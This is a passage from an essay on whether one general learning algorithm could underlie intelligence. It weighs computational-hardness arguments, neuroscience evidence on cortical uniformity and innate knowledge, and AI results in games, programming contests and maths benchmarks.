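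It also matters whether different fields have the same kind of structure. *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* suggests that the no-free-lunch theorems apply by degrees, so the more structure the world has, the better a single compact method should work. A reader replied with the counterexample of a nearly flat plain with a hundred tall, sharp spikes. The plain has plenty of structure, but anyone looking for high ground would have to find and handle each spike separately. Language and vision could likewise each be full of patterns but share few of them. The experiment with the convolutional networks is useful because it tests two kinds of data that look very different, but sorting rows of a table into categories is still far from following an argument.

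### Simple patterns that are hard to find

Even a simple pattern can be impossible to find in practice. A cipher can turn a secret 128-bit key into millions of bits that look random. The program that produces them is short, containing only the cipher's instructions and the key, so Solomonoff's method would soon predict the output almost perfectly. A real learner would have to find the key among 2¹²⁸ possibilities. At a billion billion keys a second, trying them all would take about ten trillion years, and nobody knows a much faster way to break a good cipher.

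Computer scientists study this kind of difficulty through NP-complete problems. A proposed solution to one of these problems is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds a solution quickly. In the satisfiability problem, for example, you have a logical formula and must set each variable to true or false so that the whole formula is true. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ combinations, though checking any one takes almost no time. You can translate any NP-complete problem into any other fairly efficiently, so a fast method for satisfiability would solve all of them quickly, and it would find the cipher's key as well.

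Domingos takes this equivalence as a reason to expect a single learning algorithm, and wrote that an algorithm that could learn to solve satisfiability would have "a good claim to being the Master Algorithm". Davis replied in SIAM News that the equivalence suggests the opposite. Although all these problems are in a sense the same problem, he thinks there are probably tens of thousands of different algorithms for them, depending on the details of the problem and the sort of solution people want.

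Davis is right that translating a problem can throw away what makes it manageable. A delivery company planning a short route can use the fact that nearby addresses usually belong next to each other. If the map is translated into a long logical formula, the formula still contains that fact, but in a form that is much harder to use. The company would probably also accept a route 2 per cent longer than the best one, while a satisfiability test only determines whether a solution exists.

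Domingos could reply that engineers use general satisfiability programs for many different jobs, including checking the designs of computer chips. He could also say that a master algorithm might learn which of the tens of thousands of methods to use, or discover them itself. But this second reply relies on the algorithm's ability to learn, so the equivalence of the problems no longer supports the argument.

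A 2016 post about the book on the blog Computational Complexity makes a more basic objection. It points out that circuits, networks of simple logical operations, can represent the models of all five schools. A master algorithm would then be a procedure that finds the smallest circuit that does well on the data. This is a bit like Solomonoff induction, except that a circuit always finishes, while some programs run forever. The only remaining obstacle is the amount of computation the search would take, but it is a serious one. A fast way to find the smallest circuit would break modern cryptography. Such a method would exist if P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly, but most computer scientists believe that this is false.

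Two readers of the post objected that this sets the standard too high. One said a learner only has to work on real data, not the worst case anyone could construct. The other said general intelligence only requires solving the problems that people can solve. People can't break good ciphers by looking at the output, and nobody thinks this means they lack general intelligence.

This objection shows that computational hardness doesn't rule out general intelligence. The brain is a physical system with limited computing power, so whatever people learn must be learnable within some such limit, at least with the help of what they inherit from evolution. But hardness is still a problem for Domingos's full hypothesis, which covers all knowledge, including knowledge that no person has yet found. Some of that may be as hard to find as the key to a cipher. Matching human intelligence also doesn't require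 a single method, since the brain might use several.

### How much of the existence claim survives

Mathematics rules out only the most ambitious versions of the claim that a master algorithm exists. No learner is best at every problem, and no actual program can learn every sequence that other programs can generate. If modern ciphers are secure, no practical learner can find every short pattern. One rule can learn to predict any computable source, but only with unlimited computation.

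The existence claim is more modest, because it covers only perception, language and reasoning. A method could do well at all of these and still be hopeless at codebreaking. None of the theorems counts against such a method or shows that one exists. It would work only if fields as different as vision and law shared enough structure, and if it could find that structure with a practical amount of data and computation. Goldblum and colleagues provide some evidence that different fields share structure. They provide much less evidence about how much data and computation it takes to find it, which people can mostly discover only by building learners and trying them.

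The theorems are also compatible with a single learning process that produces many specialised parts. One reader suggested that the best approach to a varied world might be "a general way of learning domain-specific optimizers".

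## Whether the brain uses one learning algorithm

Mathematics doesn't settle whether one practical method can learn perception, language and reasoning. The human brain, the only known general intelligence, learns all three. If the same learning algorithm runs throughout its cortex, then such a method has already evolved, and researchers only have to work out what it is.

### A uniform cortex

The cortex is a folded sheet a few millimetres thick, with much the same layers and types of cell almost everywhere. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that every part of it also performs the same basic operation. In his view, the visual cortex handles vision because its input comes from the eyes, while similar tissue that receives input from the ears handles sound.

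Jeff Hawkins brought this idea to a wide audience in his 2004 book *On Intelligence*. Andrew Ng later taught it in his online machine learning course as the "one learning algorithm" hypothesis. Jacob Cannell developed it furthest in a 2015 essay, *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*. He proposes that people learn all their significant mental procedures. A newborn brain would then contain only the machinery for learning and reward, a rough layout and a small library of simple circuits. The rival view, evolved modularity, is that evolution built separate programs for tasks such as recognising faces, choosing mates and watching for predators.

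One of Cannell's arguments is that the human genome is too small to specify every connection in the brain. Genes can do this for a brain with 1,000 neurons, but a human brain has about 100 trillion connections. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or 6 billion bits. Even at one bit per connection, a full wiring plan would need more than 16,000 times as much space. Genes must therefore build large regions from short recipes that repeat many times, and experience has to supply most of the detail.

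The genome is too small to specify all of the brain's wiring, and hardly anyone believes it does, but it could still hold innate programs. One per cent of the genome is 60 million bits, or about 7.5 megabytes, and a crude program for spotting faces could fit into far less.

Cannell also points out that many different learning algorithms reproduce features of the cortex when trained on suitable sensory data, and he calls this a computational proof of the hypothesis. It seems to be nearly the opposite of a proof, because if many algorithms produce the same edge detectors, we can't tell from edge detectors in the brain which algorithm produced them, or whether two areas used the same one.

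### Ferrets with visual input to the auditory cortex

A more direct test is to give a piece of cortex input from a different sense and see what it learns. Mriganka Sur's group at MIT did this with newborn ferrets. Signals from the eyes normally reach the visual cortex through a relay deep in the brain, and signals from the ears reach the auditory cortex through a different relay. The researchers destroyed some of the eye's usual targets and removed the auditory relay's input from the ears. Fibres from the eye then grew into the auditory relay. Because the researchers had left that relay's connections to the auditory cortex intact, the auditory cortex received signals from the eye as it developed.

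In a normal visual cortex, many cells respond best to edges at a particular angle, and cells that respond best to the same angle sit together in patches. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, found similar patches in the rewired auditory cortex. Roe, Pallas and colleagues, in *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex*, had already found a map of visual space there. This is a substantial change, because the auditory cortex normally maps pitch, which needs only one dimension, while a map of visual space needs two.

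The rewired cells responded more weakly than normal visual cells, and each responded to a larger area of the scene. Sur told MIT News that the rewired cortex had "less graceful organization" than normal visual cortex.

The ferrets might still have experienced light as a kind of noise, rather than seeing it with their auditory cortex. To find out, von Melchner, Pallas and Sur rewired only one side of each animal's brain for *Visual behaviour mediated by retinal projections directed to the auditory pathway* (2000). Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains that the ferrets first learned to go left for a light on the normal side and right for a sound. Then the researchers showed a light to the rewired side. If the ferrets had heard the light, they would have gone right, but they went left.

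The researchers also checked which route the ferrets were using. Damage to the ordinary visual relay on the rewired side made little difference, but when they destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets mostly stopped detecting lights on that side, though they still responded to sounds. With the rewired cortex intact, they could also distinguish striped patterns, but less finely than a ferret using its normal visual pathway.

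So the input a piece of cortex receives strongly influences what it does. Cannell's summary that auditory cortex "can become visual cortex" goes too far, because the map was coarser and the vision blurrier. Both areas also handle early sensory processing, and no experiment on ferrets could show that the same tissue would learn language.

### The case against reorganisation

Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, set three conditions for saying that a brain area has taken on a new function. It must receive a new kind of input and perform a new computation, and the animal must use the result. The ferrets met the first condition because surgeons supplied the new input. They may not have met the second, since Sur and his colleagues had themselves suggested that the primary sensory areas "perform certain similar, stereotypical operations on input regardless of modality".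 Nobody has shown that they met the third, because the main task only required them to notice a light, which they could do without a map of edge angles.

The argument in *Against cortical reorganisation* is closer to Mountcastle's idea than its title suggests. On a chart with time along the bottom and pitch up the side, a rising tone is a sloping line, so a circuit that detects rising tones may do almost the same calculation as one that detects sloping edges. However, circuits can do the same calculation without sharing a learning algorithm. If the auditory cortex already has the right sort of circuit at birth, it has less to learn when its input changes.

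Makin and Krakauer add that nobody knows what would have happened if the visual input had gone to the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning and lacks some features of the sensory areas. That experiment would be a much better test of whether one algorithm serves both perception and reasoning.

Animals and people born deaf or blind provide another kind of evidence. Some cats born deaf are better than hearing cats at locating things at the edge of their vision. When researchers cooled the part of the auditory cortex that normally locates sounds, temporarily switching it off, the advantage disappeared. Cooling the primary auditory cortex had no effect on the cats' vision. The sound-locating area seems to still locate things in these cats, but using sight instead of sound. Similarly, one brain region responds to the sight of body parts in sighted people and to the feel of them in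 people born blind.

Makin and Krakauer conclude that evolution has largely fixed what each area computes. The pattern fits specialised parts better than interchangeable ones, but each area's connections could also explain it. If an area's output goes to the circuits that turn the head, the most useful skill it could learn is locating things, whatever input it gets.

The longest argument is about amputation. One strip of cortex maps the body, with neighbouring patches responding to neighbouring body parts. *Implications of CI therapy for visual deficit training* describes research on monkeys that had lost all feeling in an arm, in which signals from the face had taken over the arm's entire patch, a distance of 10 to 14 millimetres. Makin and Krakauer reply that the face signals reach the arm's patch through the brainstem, without any new wiring in the cortex, and are much weaker in that patch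 than in the face's own area.

Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025), in *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, scanned the same people before and after surgery, which earlier studies of human amputees had not done. Three adults moved their fingers in the scanner before losing an arm, then tried to move their phantom fingers at intervals afterwards, in one case for up to five years. The researchers trained a program on the early scans to tell which finger a person was moving. On the final scans, it was right about 90 per cent of the time for two participants and 67 per cent for the third, who already had poor control of the hand before surgery. Signals from the lips had not spread into the hand area.

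Three people is a small sample, and Schone and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have seen such maps change in children. There is also some contrary evidence from adults. *Cortical Plasticity After Surgical Tendon Transfer in Tetraplegics* reports that after surgeons rerouted an elbow muscle so that patients could grip with it, the patch controlling the muscle shifted towards the hand area. That study also had very few patients.

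Even a perfectly stable adult map could have been learned rather than set by genes, just as an artificial network keeps its learned weights after training stops. The amputees also kept trying to move the missing hand, which may have helped preserve the map. These studies are good evidence that the cortex doesn't keep reassigning its territory throughout life, but weak evidence about how it first learned.

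### Two rules in one neuron

Learning changes the strength of synapses, the connections between neurons. The most common type of neuron in the cortex has two sets of branches, basal ones near the cell body and apical ones that reach towards the brain's surface. In *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*, Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025) tracked individual synapses in the motor cortex of mice that were learning a new behaviour. Apical synapses tended to strengthen when they were active at the same time as their neighbours, and basal synapses when their activity coincided with the neuron's own firing. Blocking the neuron's firing reduced strengthening in the basal synapses but did not affect the apical ones.

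UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns* contrasts a neuron that uses two learning rules with artificial networks, where all the connections typically follow a common set of rules. Even if one neuron uses two rules, the whole cortex could still use one algorithm, because two local rules can belong to a single procedure.

One learning algorithm can look like two different rules to somebody who can watch only one weight at a time. An artificial network might have an input of 1 followed by two weights in a row, 0.5 and 2, so that its output is 1 × 0.5 × 2 = 1 when the right answer is 2. With a squared-error loss and a step size of 0.1, gradient descent raises the first weight by 0.4 and the second by 0.1, and the output becomes 0.9 × 2.1 = 1.89. The first weight's change depends on the error and the strength of the second weight, while the second weight's change depends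 on the error and the signal arriving from the first.

The cortex might combine its two rules in a comparable way. Some theorists think that the basal branches receive incoming data and the apical ones receive feedback about outcomes, but this remains a hypothesis. A different pair of rules in each area would be a better argument against a single cortical algorithm, but the little evidence available hints at the reverse. Godenzini, Shai and Palmer (2022), in *Dendritic Compartmentalization of Learning-Related Plasticity*, found that when mice learned to fear a sound, neurons in the auditory cortex responded more strongly in their outermost apical branches but not in their basal ones. The two sets of branches therefore behave differently in at least two areas, though this study measured responses and didn't identify the rules behind them.

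### Learning outside the cortex

Most of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, a separate structure at the back of the head that helps coordinate movement. It learns partly from mistakes. *Climbing Fibers Provide Graded Error Signals in Cerebellar Learning* describes fibres that carry error signals to the cerebellum's main neurons, whose synapses then change.

The hippocampus, which people need for remembering events, can learn from a single occasion. According to *Synaptic plasticity through a naturalistic lens*, one strong electrical event in a neuron there can strengthen inputs that were active up to seconds before or after it. This rule is useful for an animal returning to a place where it found food once. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, learn which actions lead to reward.

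The best-known evidence that these systems do different jobs is the case of Henry Molaison. In 1953 a surgeon removed most of his hippocampus on both sides to treat his epilepsy. Molaison could still talk and reason, but he could no longer form lasting memories of what happened to him. Yet over several days he got better at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror, without remembering that he had tried it before. A person with a nearly intact cortex can therefore lose much of the ability to keep learning.

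The brain appears to use different physical mechanisms to learn from errors, rewards and unlabelled data, though a supporter of one algorithm might reply that gradient descent handles all three. The brain's mechanisms do interact. *Cerebellar climbing fibers impact experience-dependent plasticity in the mouse primary somatosensory cortex* reports that activating the cerebellum's error fibres affected how experience changed the part of the cortex that handles touch.

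Cannell accepts much of this. He lists six main subsystems and compares the basal ganglia, which learn to direct the cortex, to a computer's central processor. His universal learning machine thus has a single general method for acquiring skills inside a brain with many specialised parts. The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt went further, saying in the conversation published by Open Philanthropy that the brain has "no small computational core" and that hardly any of its decisions come from one place.

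### Byrnes's learning and steering parts

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part. The learning part, which includes the cortex, the hippocampus and the cerebellum, starts life with learning algorithms but no useful knowledge. The steering part consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem. Evolution supplied most of its contents, including hunger, pain, various reflexes and some crude detectors for things that matter to survival.

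Suppose a child bites a lemon for the first time. Innate circuits in the steering part respond to the acid by making her mouth water. The learning part receives a signal that this has happened and adjusts to predict it. Soon the sight of a lemon is enough to make her mouth water. The steering part still cannot recognize a lemon by sight, but it has trained the learning part to send it a signal when one appears.

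On this account, the cortex could be almost empty of knowledge at birth and the child would still inherit a great deal. A copy of the learning part alone could learn about anything but would have no reason to care about food or other people. This complicates the proposal that maximising reward is enough for intelligence. Animals evolved a large set of drives and training signals rather than a single simple reward, and someone who wanted to build a similar system would have to choose its drives and signals.

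Byrnes's division doesn't require one algorithm throughout the learning part, because the cortex and the cerebellum could both learn from scratch but in different ways. He also says he doesn't exactly believe what he calls the Jeff Hawkins perspective, that human intelligence has a "secret sauce" in the form of a learning algorithm very unlike deep neural networks. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, he assumes this for the sake of argument and infers that advanced AI could plausibly follow within ten years of the algorithm's discovery.

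### What infants know

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke thinks infants inherit knowledge as well as drives. According to her theory of core knowledge, they are born with separate systems for reasoning about objects, the actions of others, number and space.

In a 1983 experiment, Philip Kellman and Spelke showed four-month-old infants a rod that moved from side to side behind a block, with only its two ends visible. When the infants lost interest, the researchers took the block away and showed them either a whole rod or two short pieces with a gap between them. The infants looked longer at the two pieces. Infants tend to look longer at new things, so these infants had apparently taken the two moving ends to be a single rod. They were too young to have learned this by handling many objects.

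The main reply is that four months is plenty of time to learn by looking. An infant who is awake for nine hours a day has spent about 1,000 hours watching things move by then. When Alan Slater and his colleagues tried a similar experiment with newborns, the newborns looked longer at the whole rod, as if they had previously seen two separate pieces. The simplest explanation is that infants learn in their first four months that parts moving together usually belong together. But newborns also see poorly, which could explain the result, and a later experiment with a different kind of movement suggested that they can fill in the hidden part.

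Some evidence for innate structure avoids this problem. Surgeons have removed dense cataracts from children as old as 12 who were born with them. Makin and Krakauer report that these children could see something immediately and were susceptible to the Ponzo illusion, in which converging lines like railway tracks make one of two equal bars look longer. People often explain this illusion as a habit learned from years of looking at scenes with depth, but these children had not had that experience. Some cataracts let a little light through, but that light is unlikely to have taught the children much about perspective.

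Spelke's theory and the one-algorithm hypothesis could both be partly right. Every learner needs some inductive biases, and the expectation that things which move together belong together is one of them. The harder question is how much evolution had to build in. If it built in only a few general expectations, people acquire most of their knowledge through a general algorithm. If it built in separate systems for objects, people, number and space, the algorithm starts with knowledge that a machine's designers would have to provide, or that the machine would have to learn from much more data.

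### What the brain could show

Evidence from the brain that a master algorithm exists is strongest for fields that are most alike. Sight and hearing probably share a good deal of machinery, but the evidence that language shares it is weaker. Some children whose left hemisphere is damaged around birth develop normal language using the right. Makin and Krakauer point out that the matching areas on the right already take part in language in healthy people, so language hasn't moved into unrelated tissue. Nobody has yet shown that an arbitrary patch of cortex could learn to reason.

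Even if the whole cortex uses one learning algorithm, engineers may not have found it. In the same Open Philanthropy conversation, Yudkowsky said that if a machine reached human-level vision the way people do, we would have much stronger reason to expect its method to work on other things than if it did so another way. Gradient descent on a transformer may work differently from the brain, in which case its generality has to be judged from its own results.

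The evidence from the brain gives the least support to the claim that one learning algorithm would be enough for general intelligence. Ferrets also have a layered cortex, and if Mountcastle was right, it runs much the same algorithm as ours, yet ferrets have no language or mathematics. Proponents of scaling can answer that a ferret has far less cortex than a person and no one to teach it. Both points are true, but people also have a hippocampus, a cerebellum and innate drives, and no one has observed what a cortex would learn without them.

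## Whether general methods have displaced specialised ones

Nobody can grow a human cortex on its own to see what it would learn, but researchers can train one network design on many kinds of data and compare it with programs that people wrote for each kind. A general method has to match the specialised programs in their own fields, or come close. Covering many fields isn't enough, since the nearest-neighbour method does that too.

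### One design for many kinds of data

A transformer needs its input as a sequence. Text already is one. A digital picture is a grid of pixels, each with a number for red, green and blue, and these can be read row by row. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) turned pictures of 32 by 32 pixels into 3,072 tokens this way (32 × 32 × 3). For larger pictures, they used a second network that encodes each picture as a grid of codes from a standard list of 4,096, so that 64 by 64 pixels take only 256 tokens. Sixteen such frames make a short video of 4,096 tokens. Sound is easier to convert than pictures because a recording is already a list of measurements.

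The researchers trained separate transformers on pictures, on videos and on maths problems that a program had generated, then compared them with earlier measurements for text. In every case the loss fell smoothly as the networks grew:

$$L(N) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights and $N_0$ is a constant. $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain however large the network became, because some of the data, such as the grain in a photograph, is unpredictable. The rest of the loss is the reducible loss, and the exponent α determines how quickly it falls as $N$ grows.

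| Data | α | Fall in reducible loss with ten times the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.070 | 15% |
| Pictures (32 × 32) | 0.13 | 26% |
| Maths problems | 0.16 | 31% |
| Video | 0.24 | 42% |

(The formula for text had no separate $L_\infty$, so its figure is for the whole loss.) The best network size for a given amount of computation followed nearly the same rule for every kind of data. With ten times the computation, the best network was about five times larger.

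These curves are good evidence that one design and one update rule work on very different data. They are weaker evidence about what a single trained model can do, because each kind of data had its own network, apart from some networks that learned pictures and captions together. The researchers also changed the proportions of the design, since text favoured much wider and shallower networks than the other data did. The results were less encouraging on maths problems harder than those in training, where larger networks did better only to the extent that they had already done better on the training problems.

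*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) measured how well a single trained model, Chinchilla, could compress pictures and speech. Chinchilla is a DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights, trained almost entirely on text. Compression is a fair test of prediction, because an item to which the model gave probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store. If the model gave the byte that comes next a probability of 1/2, that byte takes 1 bit. A model that cannot predict the data at all gives each of the 256 possible bytes the same probability, so every byte takes 8 bits and the data does not shrink.

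Chinchilla reduced small patches of black-and-white photographs to 48.0 per cent of their original size, compared with 58.5 per cent for PNG, a format made for pictures. It reduced speech to 21.0 per cent, compared with 30.3 per cent for FLAC, a format made for sound. (The abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4 and 16.4 per cent, which don't match the table of results.) Chinchilla's weights didn't change during the test. It picked up the patterns in each patch or snippet of speech from the part it had already processed.

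PNG takes up a few kilobytes at most, though, while Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes. If you count the model in the compressed file, one gigabyte of pictures becomes about 140 gigabytes. That makes Chinchilla useless as a compressor. It also makes the comparison a little unfair as a test of prediction, because so large a model can store far more information than a small program can. A tiny transformer trained only on Wikipedia roughly doubled the size of the pictures, so the transformer design alone doesn't enable a model trained on text to compress images.

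*Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (2024), a follow-up to *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), reports that small transformers beat standard compressors on kinds of data they had trained on. For example, they reduced audio to 49 per cent of its original size, compared with 54 per cent for FLAC. Training a model on text, pictures and sound together made it only slightly worse at each. But the small models did not beat standard compressors on any kind of data missing from their training. A single model can therefore handle many kinds of data if it is trained on all of them, but we have much less reason to expect it to handle a kind it was not trained on.

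Developers have mostly taken that route. The large models of 2026 routinely accept text and pictures in the same conversation, and some accept speech. But they don't always use these inputs well, as their poor play on Atari games showed.

### Games

The record in games is the clearest, because the same group at DeepMind removed one piece of human help after another and measured the results. The first program, AlphaGo, learned to suggest moves by imitating human experts and then improved by playing against itself. A tree search used these suggestions to look ahead. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) describes its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which was given the rules but no human games. After three days of training, it won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players.

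AlphaGo Zero still contained some knowledge of Go. Rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change how good it is for either side, so the researchers trained on all eight versions of every position. They had also tuned the search for Go. Chess lacks these symmetries because pawns move only forward, so Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) did not use them in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. They also replaced the Go-specific tuning with one set of settings for chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), adjusting only the amount of random exploration to suit the typical number of legal moves per turn in each game.

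This program, AlphaZero, starts with a network whose weights are random. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. Suppose it gives moves A and B equal probabilities. The search tries 800 continuations, and because B keeps turning out well, 600 of them begin with B and 200 with A. Training then moves the network's probabilities towards 0.75 for B and 0.25 for A, and its estimate towards the actual result of the game. The improved network makes the next search better, and the process repeats.

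In 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It won 90 and lost 8 against Elmo, the champion shogi program, and beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40. Stockfish evaluated positions using handmade features such as king safety and pawn structure, and examined 70 million positions a second, while AlphaZero examined 80,000. But the two programs ran on very different hardware, and AlphaZero had used 5,000 specialised chips to generate its training games, so the match doesn't show that learning takes less computation. The results do support the claim in *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, that AlphaZero was the first program to show that a single program could be both general and strong.

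AlphaZero could still use the rules to work out the position after any move it was considering. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) removed this too, with a program called MuZero. One part of its network turns the board or screen into a list of numbers. A second part takes the list and a possible move, and produces a new list and the expected reward. A third part uses a list to predict the best next moves and the likely result. Training only requires the rewards, moves and results to be right, so the list doesn't have to resemble a board. If moving a knight would lose the queen, the new list has to reflect the loss, but it doesn't have to record which square the knight is on.

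MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also beat the best earlier Atari program in 42 of 57 games, although methods that don't plan had previously done best on Atari.

| Program | What the researchers removed | What they left in |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Human games | Symmetries of Go, search tuned for Go |
| AlphaZero | The symmetries and nearly all the tuning | Using the rules to look ahead |
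| MuZero | Using the rules to look ahead | Tree search, a convolutional network, an exact score |

Each removal made the method more general without making it weaker, as Sutton's bitter lesson would predict. But the trained networks were still specialised. Each game had its own network, trained from scratch, and a MuZero network that has mastered chess cannot play Go. MuZero also used somewhat different settings across domains, simulating 800 continuations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. More planning helped a lot in Go, but in Atari the benefit stopped at around 100 continuations, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate there.

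Specialised chess programs have survived. In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to judge positions and kept the program's fast search. Stockfish remained among the strongest chess programs.

### Programming contests

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) comes close to directly comparing a handmade strategy with a learned one. It tests three OpenAI models on problems from programming competitions. The first, o1, was a general model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. OpenAI then trained a copy, o1-ioi, further on programming and gave it a handmade strategy for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). The third, o3, was trained with more reinforcement learning than o1 and did not use the handmade strategy.

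For each part of a problem, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 candidate programs. It also wrote test inputs, and the researchers' software grouped programs that gave the same answers on all of them. The software then scored each group, using penalties that the researchers had tuned on problems from earlier years. It submitted up to 50 programs per problem, taking the parts in turn from hardest to easiest.

On CodeForces, a website whose contests give each competitor a rating as in chess, the models did as follows.

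| Model | Handmade selection | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | None | 1,673 |
| o1-ioi | None | 1,807 |
| o1-ioi | Reject programs that fail the public tests | 2,092 |
| o1-ioi | The full strategy | 2,214 |
| o3 | None | 2,724 |

The strategy added about 400 points to o1-ioi's score, far more than the extra training on programming did. Most of that gain came from one simple rule that any competitor would think of, while the more elaborate parts of the strategy added 122 points. Moving to o3 added another 510 points.

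At the IOI, where about 360 points earned a gold medal, o1-ioi competed live under the same limits as the human contestants and scored 213. Choosing its 50 submissions per problem at random would have scored 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions allowed per problem, its score rose to 362, so the model had often written a correct program that the selection strategy failed to pick. OpenAI later ran o3 on the same problems with 50 submissions each, and it scored 396. People still devised the rule for choosing o3's submissions, but it was very short: take the attempts that used the most computation.

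Some methods that people had designed by hand reappeared in o3's own behaviour. When an answer was hard to check, o3 often wrote a second program that was slow but obviously correct, ran both on small cases and looked for differences, though nobody had programmed it to do this. For example, if you had a clever method for finding the shortest route through 50 towns, you could check it on five towns by trying every order.

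The comparison doesn't separate the effect of strategy from that of learning, though, because OpenAI ran o3 after the contest, and o3 had more training and newer data. The results show that a better model without the strategy beat a weaker one with it. To test whether the strategy had become worthless, OpenAI would also have needed to run o3 with the full strategy, and the published comparison doesn't include that run.

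Later work suggests that such strategies still help when the model is weaker. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) generated many solutions, grouped and ranked them, and submitted solutions from each group in turn, much as OpenAI had done for o1-ioi. This brought gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, to gold-medal level on the 2025 IOI problems. The companies behind that year's other gold-level systems had mostly not disclosed their methods.

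OpenAI's system beat all but five of the 330 human contestants at the same olympiad, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). About a month later, a group of its general reasoning models solved all twelve problems at the 2025 world finals for university teams. At the AtCoder finals of 2026, which were harder still, an OpenAI model with a small harness solved all five problems in the algorithm division and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300. OpenAI says it didn't train these systems for the particular competitions, but outsiders can't easily check that. It also sponsored the AtCoder event.

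The other AtCoder division sets open-ended problems with no known ideal solution, so competitors look for the best one they can find. In 2025 Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer, narrowly beat OpenAI's model. For 2026 the organisers picked a problem meant to favour people, but OpenAI won. Dębiak told the newsletter Understanding AI (*An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition*, 2026) that people would probably have needed at least a few more days to match the model's score, though he called this hard to estimate.

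Specialised systems have also kept winning. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a method that NVIDIA researchers devised specifically for such competitions. They collected problems, generated artificial solutions, trained on both and added a procedure for repeatedly correcting a program before submitting it. They reported gold-medal performance on the IOI problems of 2025 and 2026. *AI defeats all programmers at international tournament* (Aliyeva, January 2026) reports that an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI beat 804 people in an open-ended AtCoder contest. The agent used about $1,300 of computing, mostly to run two general models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

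Specialised programming systems now start from a large language model and add something to it, so "general against specialised" no longer describes the competitors well. The addition can win a contest one year, but the next year's general model may do as well without it. I think the evidence for this pattern is fairly strong in programming, but it comes almost entirely from contests, where problems are short and a program can mark the answers.

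### Mathematics

Mathematics also moved from specialised systems to general models within two years. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google used two specialised systems, AlphaProof for formal proofs and AlphaGeometry for geometry. They solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal, but needed two to three days. In 2025 general language models from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores, though five human contestants did better, with full marks.

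*AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores in July 2026. They had received the problems after the human contestants finished, worked under a time limit and sent their solutions to the organisers for marking. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks. An investor, Deedy Das, also tried the problems on four models and reported on LinkedIn that each scored 42 out of 42. Three were general models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the fourth came from Axiom Math, a mathematics start-up. A LinkedIn post is weak evidence, but if Das marked the answers correctly, olympiad scores no longer distinguish specialised models from general ones, because both kinds can get full marks.

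FrontierMath is a set of much harder problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When it appeared in December 2024, AI systems could solve about 2 per cent of the problems, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), whose author helped to write the later ones. Within months they were solving 10 to 25 per cent, so in May 2025 Epoch brought thirty mathematicians to Berkeley to write a harder set, Tier 4, of problems that a professional might work on or pass to a very gifted student.

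In May 2026 the best result on Tier 4 came from a system with a lot of structure around its model. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes how Google's system runs several lines of investigation at once, requires rounds of review and provides tools. The system solved 23 of 48 problems, or 48 per cent, more than double the 19 per cent that Gemini 3.1 Pro, the general model inside it, solved without that structure. Epoch typed in the problems itself and Google's developers didn't see them, so this is one of the better-controlled comparisons. However, the system failed on two problems that earlier systems had solved.

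Four months later GPT-6 Astra, a general model, scored 97.6 per cent, as QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The two scores are not directly comparable, because Epoch had corrected the problems in between. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) records that Epoch revised 135 of the 350 problems across all tiers and removed another 12, so the changes affected 42 per cent of the total.

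The errors could have made a large difference. An AI-assisted review in May had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. If a third of the Tier 4 problems had wrong official answers, a perfect mathematician would have scored 67 per cent on the old set, and a system that scored 48 per cent would have solved 72 per cent of the sound problems. The true gap between the two systems might then be nearer 25 points than 50, still in the general model's favour. It would be useful to know how Google's system would score on the corrected set, and how much Google's structure would improve Astra's score, if there is still room for improvement.

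### Protein folding

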